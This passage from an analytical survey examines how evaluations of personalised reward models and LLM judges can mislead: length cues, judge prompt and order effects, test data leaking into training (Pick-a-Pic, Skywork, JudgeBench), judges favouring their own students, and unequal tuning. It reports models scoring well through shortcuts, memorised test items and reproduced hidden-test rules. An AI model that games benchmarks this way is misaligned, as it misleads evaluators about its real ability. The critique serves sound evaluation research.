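The corrected model still prefers the wrong response in more than half of the hard pairs, and style affects it as much as it affects the Skywork model. This may be because the researchers measured correlation across all responses, while accuracy depends on differences between responses to the same prompt. A model can favour the longer response to every prompt and still show little overall correlation if its scores vary a lot from prompt to prompt.

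The paper reports an average of 71.0% for the corrected model, against 70.1% for Skywork. However, the corrected model's three difficulty scores average 71.3% and its four subject scores average 73.1%, although both should match the reported figure. A lead of 0.9 points is not convincing when these averages differ by up to 2.1 points. The comparison also lacks an uncorrected model trained on the same data. The paper does include one on the original RewardBench, where the correction appears to raise accuracy from 84.7% to 87.8%.

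Cues matter even more when only one of the models has trained on the target data. In this invented example, the chosen response is the longer one in 70% of pairs:

| | Share of pairs | Length-only rule | Off-the-shelf model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response is longer | 70% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Chosen response is shorter | 30% | 0% | 70% | 46% |
| All pairs | 100% | 70% | 70% | 74% |
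| Both kinds weighted equally | – | 50% | 70% | 66% |

The new model beats the off-the-shelf model by four points on the test set, but would lose by four if length favoured neither response. The chosen responses may be longer because these users prefer long responses, in which case the model has learned something true about them. But if the length comes from how the researchers produced the responses, the win is misleading and the advantage will disappear in use.

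*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 8,298 response pairs, each with a description of an imaginary user. Human evaluators picked the response that suited the user better. The easy pairs set a personalised response against a generic or unsuitable one. The researchers took an off-the-shelf reward model that also gives a separate verbosity rating, and always chose the response it rated more verbose. This rule was right in 84% of easy pairs with questions written for the user and 82% of those with general questions, while the model's overall score was right in only 77% and 79%. An off-the-shelf model that resists length bias would be at a disadvantage on these pairs. On the hard pairs, where both responses are personalised, the verbosity rule was right in only 61% and 67%.

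Tao and colleagues also trained two small reward models on 10,000 pairs without human labels. GPT-4o-mini wrote the chosen response in each pair with the user description and the rejected response without it. Training improved the models' scores on the benchmark, but they could have learned to recognise longer responses, or ones that mention personal details, without learning to judge whether the details suited the user.

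The method in *PersRM-R1* may have benefited from a similar cue. Given a sample of an author's writing, the model has to pick which of two texts is closer in style. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on news articles from 77.6% to 93.8%, while three off-the-shelf reward models scored between 65% and 68%. In the training pairs, the chosen text was the author's own or a lightly edited version of it, while some rejected texts were by other authors and some by language models. If the test pairs were built the same way, a model can get many of them right by spotting machine-written text. Reporting accuracy only for pairs in which people wrote both texts would show whether the trained model relies on this cue. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 94.3% without this training, so the training did not give the smaller model an ability that larger off-the-shelf models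 lack.

### How the judge's prompt changes its score

An LLM judge's score depends on both the model and the prompt, including the order in which the prompt presents the responses. Suppose a judge recognises the better response in 60% of pairs and picks the first response in the rest. Its accuracy is 100% if the better response always comes first and 60% if it always comes second. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, averaging the results gives 80%, while counting contradictory verdicts as wrong gives 60%. Huang and colleagues average over both orders, while *Personalized RewardBench* puts each pair in a random order. Random order removes the bias on average but leaves more noise than averaging over both orders.

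Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, measured order effects separately from the effects of wording and chance. They collected more than a million judgments from six judges, varied both the prompt and the order of the responses, and repeated each call. The total disagreement between verdicts then splits into four parts:

total = wording + order + interaction of wording and order + randomness between identical calls

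In one comparison, randomness made up 76% of the total for a Qwen model and 88.5% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. Order was the largest source for Gemma 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Repeating the same prompt would therefore help when Qwen or GPT-OSS is the judge, but would leave much of the problem with Gemma 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero does not make a judge less sensitive to its prompt. For one Qwen model, it cut disagreement between identical calls from 35% to 0.6%, while the effect of wording grew almost fivefold. A simple estimate misses this growth because random variation makes equivalent prompts look different. With *K* prompts and *R* calls for each prompt and order, the wording estimate is too high by:

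(*K* − 1) / (2*KR*) × disagreement between identical calls

With 48 prompts and 4 calls, the error is 0.0433 at the normal temperature and 0.0007 at temperature zero. Subtracting it from the simple estimate, which was 0.0546 at both temperatures, leaves 0.0113 and 0.0539 respectively. A judge at temperature zero may therefore give the same result on every run but a different result with another reasonable prompt.

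Rules for unclear verdicts can matter as much as the prompt. Feng and colleagues also had the Qwen model vote four times on each pair, twice in each order. At temperature zero, more pairs ended in a two-two tie. Settling ties with a coin flip, instead of treating them as no answer, changed the estimated effect of temperature on accuracy by 9.8 points. On the benchmark JudgeBench, 82% of Claude Haiku 4.5's outputs contained no valid verdict. Counting these as mistakes would make the model look like a very poor judge when the real problem might be the output format.

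Researchers also have to decide whether the judge should choose between responses or rate each one. Choosing lets the judge compare responses directly, which helps when they differ in a detail, but their order can affect its choice. Rating avoids this because the judge sees one response at a time, which is also closer to how a reward model works. But ratings often tie.

Malik and colleagues tried both formats on RewardBench 2 and reported the better result for each judge, which slightly inflates the judges' scores. The standard error of an average near 80% on this benchmark is about 1.1 points, and the higher of two equally good, independent runs exceeds the true value by 0.56 standard errors on average, or about 0.6 points. The actual inflation should be smaller because both runs use the same benchmark prompts. Reporting the better result is a reasonable way to avoid underestimating a judge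 used as the baseline, but if the judge is the proposed method, researchers should choose its prompt on separate validation data.

### Controls that make the comparison readable

A few extra runs can show where a lead over an off-the-shelf model comes from. Suppose an off-the-shelf model scores 70% and a new personalised model scores 77%. The researchers retrain the new model without profiles, changing nothing else, and it scores 76%. Six of the seven points come from its backbone or training data, and the profiles add one.

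This no-profile version should be trained separately. Deleting the profiles only at test time gives the model inputs unlike those in its training data, and the resulting drop in performance could make the profiles look more useful than they are. The responses also should not reveal the profile. In *Personalized RewardBench*, both responses to the PhD student mention details from earlier posts, so even a judge without the profile has some information about the user.

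An off-the-shelf judge needs no training, so running it without the user's profile takes only a second prompt. Tao and colleagues ran judges with a description of the user, with retrieved material related to the user, and with neither. The description helped consistently, but the retrieved material made little difference. A comparison would therefore favour a paper's own model if that model received a written description and the baseline received only raw history. *Personalized RewardBench* found that raw profiles lowered the accuracy of off-the-shelf models, but that accuracy often improved when a separate model turned the profile into a predicted rubric. The baseline should get the user information in a form it can use.

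Shuffling the profiles among test users can overstate how much the profiles help. If the new model's score falls from 77% to 72%, the model clearly uses the profiles, but they may add less than five points, because a wrong profile can be worse than none. The one-point difference between the new model and the version without profiles is the better estimate.

Finally, a length-only rule takes almost no compute to run. Researchers can use the training data to decide whether the rule should prefer longer or shorter responses, then report its accuracy on the test set. They should also report each model's accuracy separately for the pairs that the rule gets right and wrong. If the new model leads only on the pairs that the rule gets right, it may have learned little more than the rule. The same test works for a rule based on formatting or a small classifier trained on function words.

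## How much can leaked test data change the result?

None of these controls detects whether a model was trained on the test pairs. A model trained on them will beat a length-only rule and most baselines, and its lead will look like skill. On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between generated images, leakage gave one model enough of an advantage to reverse its ranking against another.

### A reversed ranking on Pick-a-Pic

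Kirstain and colleagues trained a reward model called PickScore on the first version of Pick-a-Pic. Part of that training data ended up in the test set of a later, larger version. Chen and colleagues measured the overlap when they compared PickScore with the single-prototype version of PAL. The later test set has 18,391 pairs, excluding ties. Of these, 10,587 (58%) also appear in the first version's training or validation data, which leaves 7,804 clean pairs.

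Both models start from CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text. PickScore's developers retrained much of CLIP, while PAL uses it unchanged and adds a small network trained on its representations. The last column of the table averages the results for the two kinds of pairs, weighted by the number of each.

| Model | Preference data | Clean pairs | Overlapping pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
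| Untrained CLIP | None | 62.6% | 58.6% | 60.3% |
| PickScore | Version 1 | 68.0% | 74.2% | 71.6% |
| PAL on CLIP | Version 2 | 70.5% | 68.7% | 69.5% |
| PAL on CLIP | Version 1 | 70.0% | 79.3% | 75.4% |
| PAL on PickScore | Version 2 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 72.8% |

For PickScore and for PAL trained on version 2, the calculation is:

PickScore = (10,587 × 74.2% + 7,804 × 68.0%) / 18,391 = 71.6%

PAL = (10,587 × 68.7% + 7,804 × 70.5%) / 18,391 = 69.5%

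On the whole test set, PickScore would lead by about 2 points. On the clean pairs, it trails by about 2.5.

Untrained CLIP scores 4 points lower on the overlapping pairs than on the clean pairs, and PAL trained on version 2 scores 1.8 points lower, so the overlapping pairs are not easier. If PickScore had dropped by similar amounts, it would have scored between 64% and 66% on the overlapping pairs instead of 74.2%. Leakage therefore added roughly 8 to 10 points on those pairs, and about 5 to 6 points on the test set as a whole. Without an untrained model for comparison, a reader would see only the 6-point difference between PickScore's scores on the overlapping and clean pairs, and would underestimate the effect of leakage.

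PickScore's lead disappears on the clean pairs, but this doesn't show which method is better. PAL scores 70.0% when trained on the same data as PickScore, so about half a point of its advantage comes from the extra data in version 2. On the version 1 test set, which neither model had trained on, PickScore scores 71.9% and PAL 71.1%.

Even if both models have trained on test pairs, one can gain more from them than the other. When both are trained on version 1, PAL leads PickScore by 2.0 points on the clean pairs and 5.2 points on the overlapping ones. The full test set would show a lead of 3.8 points, nearly twice the real lead.

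Leakage can also enter through the backbone. Chen and colleagues trained PAL on version 2 again, using PickScore's representations instead of CLIP's. PAL's training data had not changed, but its score rose from 68.7% to 74.8% on the overlapping pairs and fell from 70.5% to 70.2% on the clean pairs. A researcher who checked only the data used to train PAL would find nothing wrong, and would conclude from the full test set that PickScore's representations are 3.4 points better than CLIP's.

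### RewardBench prompts in Skywork's training data

PickScore had been trained on complete test items, including the prompt, both images and the user's choice. If only the prompts overlap, the leakage is weaker and may not raise scores.

The best-known example is the first generation of Skywork reward models, which topped the original RewardBench. Their training set, described in *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), contained about 82,000 pairs from public sources. A third of the pairs came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated by Llama 3.1 405B. Magpie Ultra's developers gave Llama only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model generated a user's question and then an answer.

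The maintainers of RewardBench told the Skywork team that about 5,000 of these made-up questions might overlap with RewardBench prompts. They suspect that Meta trained Llama on the prompts and that the model reproduced them instead of inventing new ones. This is plausible because RewardBench took some of its prompts from older collections, which drew on widely used training data. If they are right, the overlap arose without anyone copying the benchmark into the training set.

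Liu and colleagues measured the overlap with a program from the RewardBench maintainers that looks for n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words, in both datasets. It searches for runs of seven to thirteen words. They also ran it on two other popular training sets:

| Training set | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
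| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork, original | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, after removal | 460 | 445 |

Removing the matching pairs that came from Magpie Ultra cut the number of matching training prompts by 92%, but it cut the number of RewardBench prompts with a match by only a third.

When trained on the reduced dataset, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 92.5% to 93.1% and the 27-billion-parameter model from 93.8% to 94.3%. If the overlap had inflated the original scores, both models should have done worse. Removing every matching pair gave almost the same results.

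The scores did not fall because the overlapping training pairs shared only their prompts with RewardBench. Both answers in each pair came from Llama, and the label came from another reward model, ArmoRM. Training on these pairs does not teach a model which of RewardBench's own two responses is better.

It is less clear why the scores rose. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs taught preferences that conflict with those in RewardBench, but they did not examine the pairs closely enough to confirm this. They also stopped the new training runs early based on a validation set, and do not mention doing so in their description of the original runs. The gains may also be due to chance, since the standard error of a score near 93% on RewardBench's 2,985 items is about half a point. The results suggest that the overlap gave the original models no measurable advantage, but they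 are weak evidence that removing it makes a model better.

Overlap between a popular training dataset and the test data affects many models at once. In a later paper, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench build on the same earlier model or use very similar training data. If such data did leak answers, comparisons among these 16 models might still be roughly fair, but a new model trained on clean data would be at a disadvantage against nearly all of them.

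### Zhilin Wang's test of Skywork-Reward-V2

Leakage is harder to assess in the second generation of Skywork models, released in July 2025, because the team did not publish the training data. An experimental 8-billion-parameter version called "40M" scored higher than all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks. It scored 96% on RM-Bench, where the previous best was 86%.

In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang found these gains suspiciously large. All the benchmarks except RewardBench 2 had been public since about October 2024, so their test items could have entered the training data. Wang also noticed that models built on Llama 3.1 did much better than those built on the newer Qwen3, and suspected that Llama had already been trained on some of the test material. With the same preference data and 8 billion parameters, the Llama version averages 85.8% across the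 seven benchmarks and the Qwen3 version 79.3%. The Qwen3 version does better on Huang and colleagues' legal tasks, but those are in Chinese, which may favour Qwen.

Wang did not have the training data, so he or she looked for indirect evidence in JudgeBench. The benchmark's knowledge category has 154 items based on multiple-choice questions. Each prompt ends with an instruction to repeat the letter of the answer five times, for example "KKKKK", so that a program can find it. Wang deleted this instruction from the prompts and the five letters from the responses. The responses still gave the answer once, so a reward model that judges whether the answer is right should score about the same. A noticeably lower score would suggest that the reward model relies on the benchmark's wording.

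| Model | Original | Edited | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 8B, 40M version | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 points |
| V2, Llama 8B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 points |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 points |
| First generation, Llama 8B, original data | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 points |
| First generation, Llama 8B, after removal | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 points |

A fall of about 5 points probably does not indicate leakage. The first-generation model trained on the original data fell by that much, and the Skywork team released that data in September 2024, about a month before JudgeBench appeared. The repeated letters may simply make the answer easier to find.

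The 40M version's score fell more than twice as much as any of the others. It led the standard V2 Llama model by almost 6 points on the original items but trailed it by 3 on the edited ones. The main difference between the two is that the team also trained the 40M version on pairs from a pool of 14 million it had initially discarded, with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. Wang concludes that the extra data gave the model an advantage that depended on the benchmark's format.

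With only 154 items, the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The 40M version lost 21 correct answers on balance, and the standard V2 Llama model lost 7. Wang does not give the number of answers that changed in each direction. If no wrong answer became right for either model, then treating the changes as independent gives:

*z* = (21 − 7) / √(21 + 7) = 2.6

If ten wrong answers became right for each model, then 31 right answers must have become wrong for the 40M version and 17 for the other model. The *z* would then be 14 / √68, or 1.7. The difference is therefore suggestive, and the test is worth repeating with more items.

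Even a reliable difference would not prove that the model had trained on JudgeBench. The extra data might have contained other questions in the same format, which would also teach a model to use the five letters. Wang calls the design imperfect and says the model "possibly (but not definitively)" gained from such practices. The test also covers only one category of one benchmark. On RewardBench 2, the 40M version scored 86.5%, higher than any earlier model. Leakage is unlikely to explain all of that score, because RewardBench 2 uses mostly new prompts and came out only a month before the Skywork models.

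The Skywork paper describes two checks for leaked data. First, Liu and colleagues removed every training item that shared a run of thirteen words with the opening prompt of a benchmark item. Then they searched the prompts and both responses for shared runs of five to thirteen words and had the matches reviewed by a language model, which classified all the newly found ones as harmless. The model's version number suggests it dates from late July 2025, so the team probably ran the second check after Wang's post.

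These checks make large-scale copying unlikely if the language model judged the matches correctly. They would not detect paraphrased test items, because the language model reviewed only passages that the word search found. They also do not explain why the 40M version depended so heavily on five repeated letters.

### Labels that share a source with the model

A model can have an unfair advantage without seeing any test items if it is closely related to the source of the test labels. In PersonalLLM, for example, existing reward models simulate the users. If a paper also uses one of those models as an off-the-shelf baseline, that baseline is scored against labels it helped produce.

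Suppose a dataset has eight users, each simulated by a single reward model, as in the version that Dong and colleagues used. Suppose also that any two reward models agree on two-thirds of pairs. An outside reward model then scores 66.7% on average. A baseline that is itself one of the eight users scores 100% for that user and 66.7% for the other seven:

(100% + 7 × 66.7%) / 8 = 70.8%

A reward model that helped label the data gains 4 points over an equally good model that did not. A personalised method that uses one of the eight labelling models as its backbone could gain a similar advantage. The original PersonalLLM mixes ten reward models for each user, which spreads the advantage over all users instead of concentrating it on one. Papers that use such data should exclude the labelling models, and any closely related models, from both the baselines and the backbones.

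Training a reward model on labels from one of its baselines does not distort the comparison if the test labels come from elsewhere. ArmoRM labelled 73% of the training pairs for the first Skywork models and is also one of their baselines. The Skywork models may have inherited some of its preferences, but ArmoRM did not label RewardBench, so agreeing with it does not automatically raise their scores there.

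Benchmarks can also reuse data that some of the tested models were trained on. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds its test from HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF, two public collections of rated responses. Both are part of Preference 700K, the training data of FsfairX, one of the reward models tested. Some of FsfairX's score may therefore come from having trained on the same ratings. Counting the shared items would show how serious the problem is.

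A subtler problem arises when a language model judges another model that learned from its outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. To avoid earlier influences, they started with copies that had not yet learned to follow instructions. The students then answered questions from two benchmarks, and the three large models judged which student's answers were better.

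For two large models A and B, the researchers calculate:

leakage score = ½ × [(*W*_AA − *M*_A) / *M*_A + (*W*_BB − *M*_B) / *M*_B]

*W*_AA is the win rate that judge A gives its own student, and *M*_A is the average of the win rates that both judges give that student. The terms for B are defined the same way. Suppose judge A gives its own student a 60% win rate and judge B gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, so the first term is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%. These win rates also mean that judge B gives its own student 60% and judge A gives that student 40%, so the second term and the final score are also 20%.

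Averaged over the two benchmarks, the scores for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair were 24% and 28%, depending on the student model. They were 16% and 22% for Llama and Gemini, and close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. If the two students were equally good, a score of 28% would mean that each judge gave its own student a 64% win rate.

The measure compares the two judges with each other, so a score near zero could mean either that neither is biased or that GPT-4o and Llama share a bias towards the same student. Scores were larger for smaller students and when a higher share of the training data came from the judge. Li and colleagues suggest that small models learn mainly superficial features such as format, which the judge then recognises as good.

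This experiment tested chat models, but the same problem can affect reward models when a language model labels the test set. For example, GPT-4o imitates the participants in one version of PRISM. GPT-4o would be an unfairly strong baseline there, and a reward model that learned from GPT-4o's judgments would have an advantage over one that learned from people. Testing with labels from real participants, or from an unrelated language model, would show how much of a model's lead depends on the labeller.

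### Finding leaked data

When the training data is public, researchers usually search it for shared n-grams, which are runs of consecutive words, and the results depend heavily on the length of run they choose. The question "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" has eleven words, so a search for thirteen-word runs would miss even an exact copy. A search for seven-word runs would find the copy but miss the paraphrase "What removes red wine stains from a cotton shirt?" It would also flag many unrelated prompts that share a stock phrase. Even with thirteen-word runs, about 23% of the matches in the Skywork-Reward-V2 data were false alarms. Zhilin Wang points out that word searches can also miss multiple-choice questions if somebody has shuffled the options or written "a." instead of "A)".

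Searching by meaning can catch paraphrases. A program converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the closest training prompts for each test prompt, and passes them to a language model to check whether they mean the same thing. The search should include responses and labels where possible, since a shared prompt may be harmless, unlike a shared label. If researchers find overlap, they can report accuracy separately for clean and overlapping pairs and use an untrained backbone to check whether the two groups differ in difficulty, as Chen and colleagues did.

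Many developers don't publish their training data, so researchers have to test the model's behaviour instead. Wang's method of editing irrelevant details works for any reward model that researchers can run. It needs comparison models, because the edit itself may make the items harder.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a more direct test for backbones. The researchers took four recent open models that had not yet been trained to act as chatbots, gave each one a few solved examples and a benchmark question, and let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then reproduced other questions from the same test set. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any options and the reference answer, none of which was in its input.

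The models differed widely in how much of the tests they reproduced. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval (a programming test), 85% of OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K (a mathematics test). DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and under 1% of GSM8K. For some tests, such as HellaSwag and MATH-500, none of the four models reproduced any items.

To see how leakage affects the ranking, the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong and recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks. ERNIE fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and from first place to last. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

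The new ranking probably overstates the effect, because a model that has memorised an item may also be able to solve it. On HumanEval, ERNIE's score fell from 100% to 3.7%, but leaked items make up 96.3% of the test, so it solved all the others. On OpenBookQA, it correctly answered about 97% of the items it had not reproduced, against 98.6% of all items. Either ERNIE is good at these tests anyway, or it has also memorised items it did not reproduce.

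None of the 20 benchmarks is for reward models, but some supply questions for benchmarks that are. The correctness part of PPE draws on five existing tests, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. ERNIE reproduced 35% of the main version of GPQA with the answers. Suppose a reward model built on ERNIE always recognises the right response to those questions and is right 65% of the time on the rest. Its accuracy on GPQA would be:

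35% × 100% + 65% × 65% = 77%

That is 12 points higher than without leakage, which would raise the average over the five tests by about 2.4 points. Searching the reward model's preference data would not reveal the cause.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also found signs of leakage in chatbots and agents. When asked to list its instructions for a set of 66 computer tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro included rules that appeared only in the hidden tests on 34 of them, while the earlier Kimi K3 did so on 6. An automatic judge made these counts, and a capable model might guess some of the rules, such as the usual vocal ranges in a Bach chorale, but the large difference between the two versions is harder to explain by guessing. Researchers use chatbots like these as judges, so a strong off-the-shelf baseline may also have been trained on the test data.

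Four backbones and three preference datasets are too few to estimate how common leakage is, but they do show that leakage varies too much between models to assume it affects both sides of a comparison equally.

### Keeping test data out of training

A private test set prevents most leakage, because developers cannot train on data they have never seen. Wang recommends this for at least some reward model benchmarks. But outsiders cannot check the labels in a private set or look for shortcuts such as length. Running a commercial judge on the set also sends the prompts and responses to the company that owns the judge, so the data may not stay private for long.

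Wang also wants leaderboards to state whether a model's developers have published its training data, its weights only, or neither. RewardBench already marks models whose training data is known to overlap with the benchmark, but developers can avoid the mark by keeping their data secret. Developers who publish their data risk more criticism, even though their results are easier to trust.

Another approach is to test only on data created after every model in the comparison was trained, including the backbones and any model that supplied labels. Such a test set becomes less useful as newer models appear, so it needs a steady supply of new prompts and judgments.

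Ryan and colleagues tested their personas with seven judges on two datasets, and accuracy improved in 12 of the 14 cases. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on Chatbot Arena, where both were already the most accurate judges without personas. On PRISM, the personas helped both models. Ryan and colleagues consider it plausible that Google tuned Gemini 2.5 on Chatbot Arena votes. Such leakage would produce this pattern, but so would a model that is good at predicting what Arena users like, and the differences come from single runs. If Gemini's advantage on Arena disappeared on votes cast after its release, leakage would be the more likely explanation.

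## How do unequal tuning, training data and compute distort the result?

Even with clean test data, a comparison is unfair if the researchers tuned one model more thoroughly than the other. Training a reward model means choosing a learning rate (how much each step changes the model), a number of epochs (passes over the training data) and several other settings. Researchers usually try several combinations and keep the best, and they have an incentive to try more combinations for their own method than for the baseline.

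### How search effort creates a gap

Suppose a new method and a baseline are equally good. Across reasonable settings, the accuracy of each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 68% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If researchers try *n* settings, they can expect this from the best one:

expected best = mean + *c*ₙ × standard deviation

Here *c*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for 3 draws, 1.87 for 20 and 2.81 for 240. With 20 settings for the new method and 3 for the baseline, the expected scores are 70.8% and 69.3%, so the paper reports a gain of 1.5 points even though the methods do not differ.

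If the settings really differ in quality, the winning model is better for anyone who uses it. But this doesn't show that the method is better, because 20 tuning trials would have improved the baseline just as much.

Choosing the settings on the test set adds a second bias, because the best score is then partly lucky. With 500 test pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 2 points. Models trained with different settings make many of the same mistakes, so suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.75. This leaves about 1 point of luck specific to each setting. If *s* is the real spread between settings and *e* is this luck, the best of *n* settings exceeds the average one by:

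reported advantage = *c*ₙ × √(*s*² + *e*²)

real advantage = *c*ₙ × *s*² / √(*s*² + *e*²)

For 20 settings, with *s* = 1.5 and *e* = 1, the reported advantage is 3.4 points and the real one is 2.3. Choosing the setting on a separate validation set would remove the 1.1 points due to luck from the reported score, but not the 2.3 points gained by searching. The same applies to choosing among checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Saving five per run and reporting the best on the test set raises the number of candidates from 20 to 100, though checkpoints from the same run are similar.

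A small validation set also makes tuning less effective. Ryan and colleagues tuned on 19 validation users for Chatbot Arena, with about ten pairs each. If they scored only the last 30% of each user's conversations, as they did for test users, they had about 60 pairs for comparing settings. Under the assumptions above, *e* would then be about 3.2 points, and a search would achieve less than half the improvement possible with a very large validation set.

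Real training runs can vary much more than in this example. Malik and colleagues trained one backbone on one dataset with three learning rates, each for one, two and three epochs. They chose learning rates that are common in the literature. These are the scores on RewardBench 2:

| Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2% | 60.1% | 60.0% |
| 0.000003 | 60.0% | 63.5% | 61.9% |
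| 0.00002 | 55.6% | 52.9% | 49.8% |

The best and worst runs differ by 13.7 points, even though they use the same method, backbone and data. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, or 2.1 excluding the highest learning rate.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a remedy, which is to report the expected best score for every search budget instead of a single best score. Researchers sort the validation scores of all N settings they tried, from *v*₁ (lowest) to *v*_N (highest), and calculate:

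expected best of *n* = Σ *v*ᵢ × [(*i*/N)ⁿ − ((*i* − 1)/N)ⁿ]

The bracket is the probability that *v*ᵢ is the highest of *n* scores drawn at random, with replacement. For the nine runs in the table, the expected best is 57.9% with one trial, 61.2% with three, 62.0% with five and 62.8% with nine. Plotting the expected best against the number of trials for each method lets readers compare methods at the same number of trials. The curves may cross, so that one method is better with three trials and the other with fifty.

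### The precedent from recommender systems

Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) found that weak baselines had for years misled research on recommender systems, which predict what people will buy or watch. In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, they tested matrix factorisation, an old method that describes each user and each film with a short list of numbers, on a popular collection of ten million film ratings. Earlier papers had reported scores for this baseline that were too low. When carefully set up, it beat the published results of every newer method they considered.

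In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural recommendation methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Well-tuned simple methods often beat six of these, and the seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

Personalised reward models closely resemble these systems. LoRe and PReF, for example, describe each user with a short list of weights, much as matrix factorisation does. The precedent is a good reason to check how researchers tuned the baselines for personalised reward models, though it doesn't prove that those baselines are weak too.

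### What reward-model papers report about tuning

The table compares four papers that test several personalised methods. One paper not mentioned earlier, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026), proposes a method called VRF. VRF estimates a range of possible tastes for each user instead of a single one, and learns less from pairs where the prediction is uncertain.

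| | Tuning of the baselines | Tuning of the paper's own method |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | Searches on validation users, including 27 network shapes for Group Preference Optimization | Automatic search for the persona-writing prompt, then 10 trials per user at each of two steps |
| Dong and colleagues | Number of epochs searched; other settings of three personalised methods copied from their papers | No method proposed |
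| Lee and colleagues | "Original protocols", with no list of the settings tried | Search over a grid of 240 combinations |
| *Using Context Is Not Enough* | Original code and guidelines, with no list of the settings tried | One combination reported, with no description of the search |

Dong and colleagues have no method of their own to favour, but copied settings can still put a method at a disadvantage. One method they tested, Variational Preference Learning (VPL), converts a user's earlier choices into a list of numbers and feeds it to the reward model. On PersonalLLM, its accuracy matches the pooled model's to the nearest percentage point for all eight users. Unless the figures were miscopied, VPL had learned to ignore the user information. Lee and colleagues describe this as a known failure of VPL when users supply little feedback. Better settings might have prevented it, so the result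 is weak evidence of what VPL can do.

The baselines in Lee and colleagues' paper also seem poorly tuned. On the version of PersonalLLM where users differ most, the pooled model scores 90.4%, while the four personalised baselines score between 86.6% and 89.0%. VPL, PAL and LoRe score below the pooled model even on users from the training data. This is surprising because a personalised method can usually match a pooled model by ignoring the user. Either these methods overfitted, or their settings did not suit the task.

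VRF scored 95.3% on the same data. On PRISM, its lead is much smaller, at 61.8% against 60.8% for PAL, the best baseline. If Lee and colleagues tried three settings for PAL and 240 for VRF, a standard deviation of half a point between settings would be enough to produce that lead. The true effect of the search is probably smaller, because neighbouring combinations in a grid give similar results. For the search to explain VRF's 4.9-point lead over the pooled model on PersonalLLM, the standard deviation would have to be 2.5 points, which is less plausible.

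The paper does not describe a validation set, so the researchers may have chosen the settings on test data. PRISM has about 11,000 test pairs, so this would probably inflate the score by less than a point through luck, but VRF leads PAL by only a point.

*Using Context Is Not Enough* does not mention a validation set either, and its simplest personalised baseline, which includes four of the user's earlier choices in the prompt, overfitted. On UF-P-2, with the smaller backbone, this baseline predicts 97% of the training pairs correctly but only 53% of the test pairs, compared with 75% for the paper's own method. The researchers attribute this to the way language models process examples in a prompt, and their experiment with reversed labels supports this explanation. But the baseline might also have done better with fewer training epochs, and only a documented hyperparameter search could rule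 that out.

Readers also cannot check a baseline by looking up its score in another paper, because papers use different versions of PersonalLLM. The pooled model scores about 50% in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, 74% in Dong and colleagues' paper and between 90% and 95% in Lee and colleagues' paper. Lee and colleagues make the choice easy by pairing each user's highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring of eight.

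In re-tuning studies of recommender systems, researchers with no new method to promote tune existing methods as well as they can. None of the four papers is a study of this kind. Ryan and colleagues come closest because they tuned every method, but the pooled model in their comparison had far more training data than the personalised ones.

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a method to see how much it contributes, and the reduced version needs tuning too. When Lee and colleagues replaced VRF's special loss with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, accuracy on PRISM fell from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the 60.1% of a plain pooled model. The special loss may be essential to the rest of the method. But the paper lists the best settings only for the full version, and if the reduced version used the same settings, poor tuning may explain part of the fall.

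### How much the backbone and data matter

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models to find out which choices matter. Some started from Tulu 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1. The institute trained Tulu in stages, first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on preference pairs (direct preference optimisation) and finally with reinforcement learning. The table gives the best RewardBench 2 score for each combination of backbone and preference data:

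| Backbone | Tulu data (270,000 pairs) | Skywork data (80,000 pairs) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, example answers only | 63.5% | 66.7% | 68.2% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference pairs | 62.0% | 66.0% | 68.7% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 62.5% | 65.2% | 68.7% |
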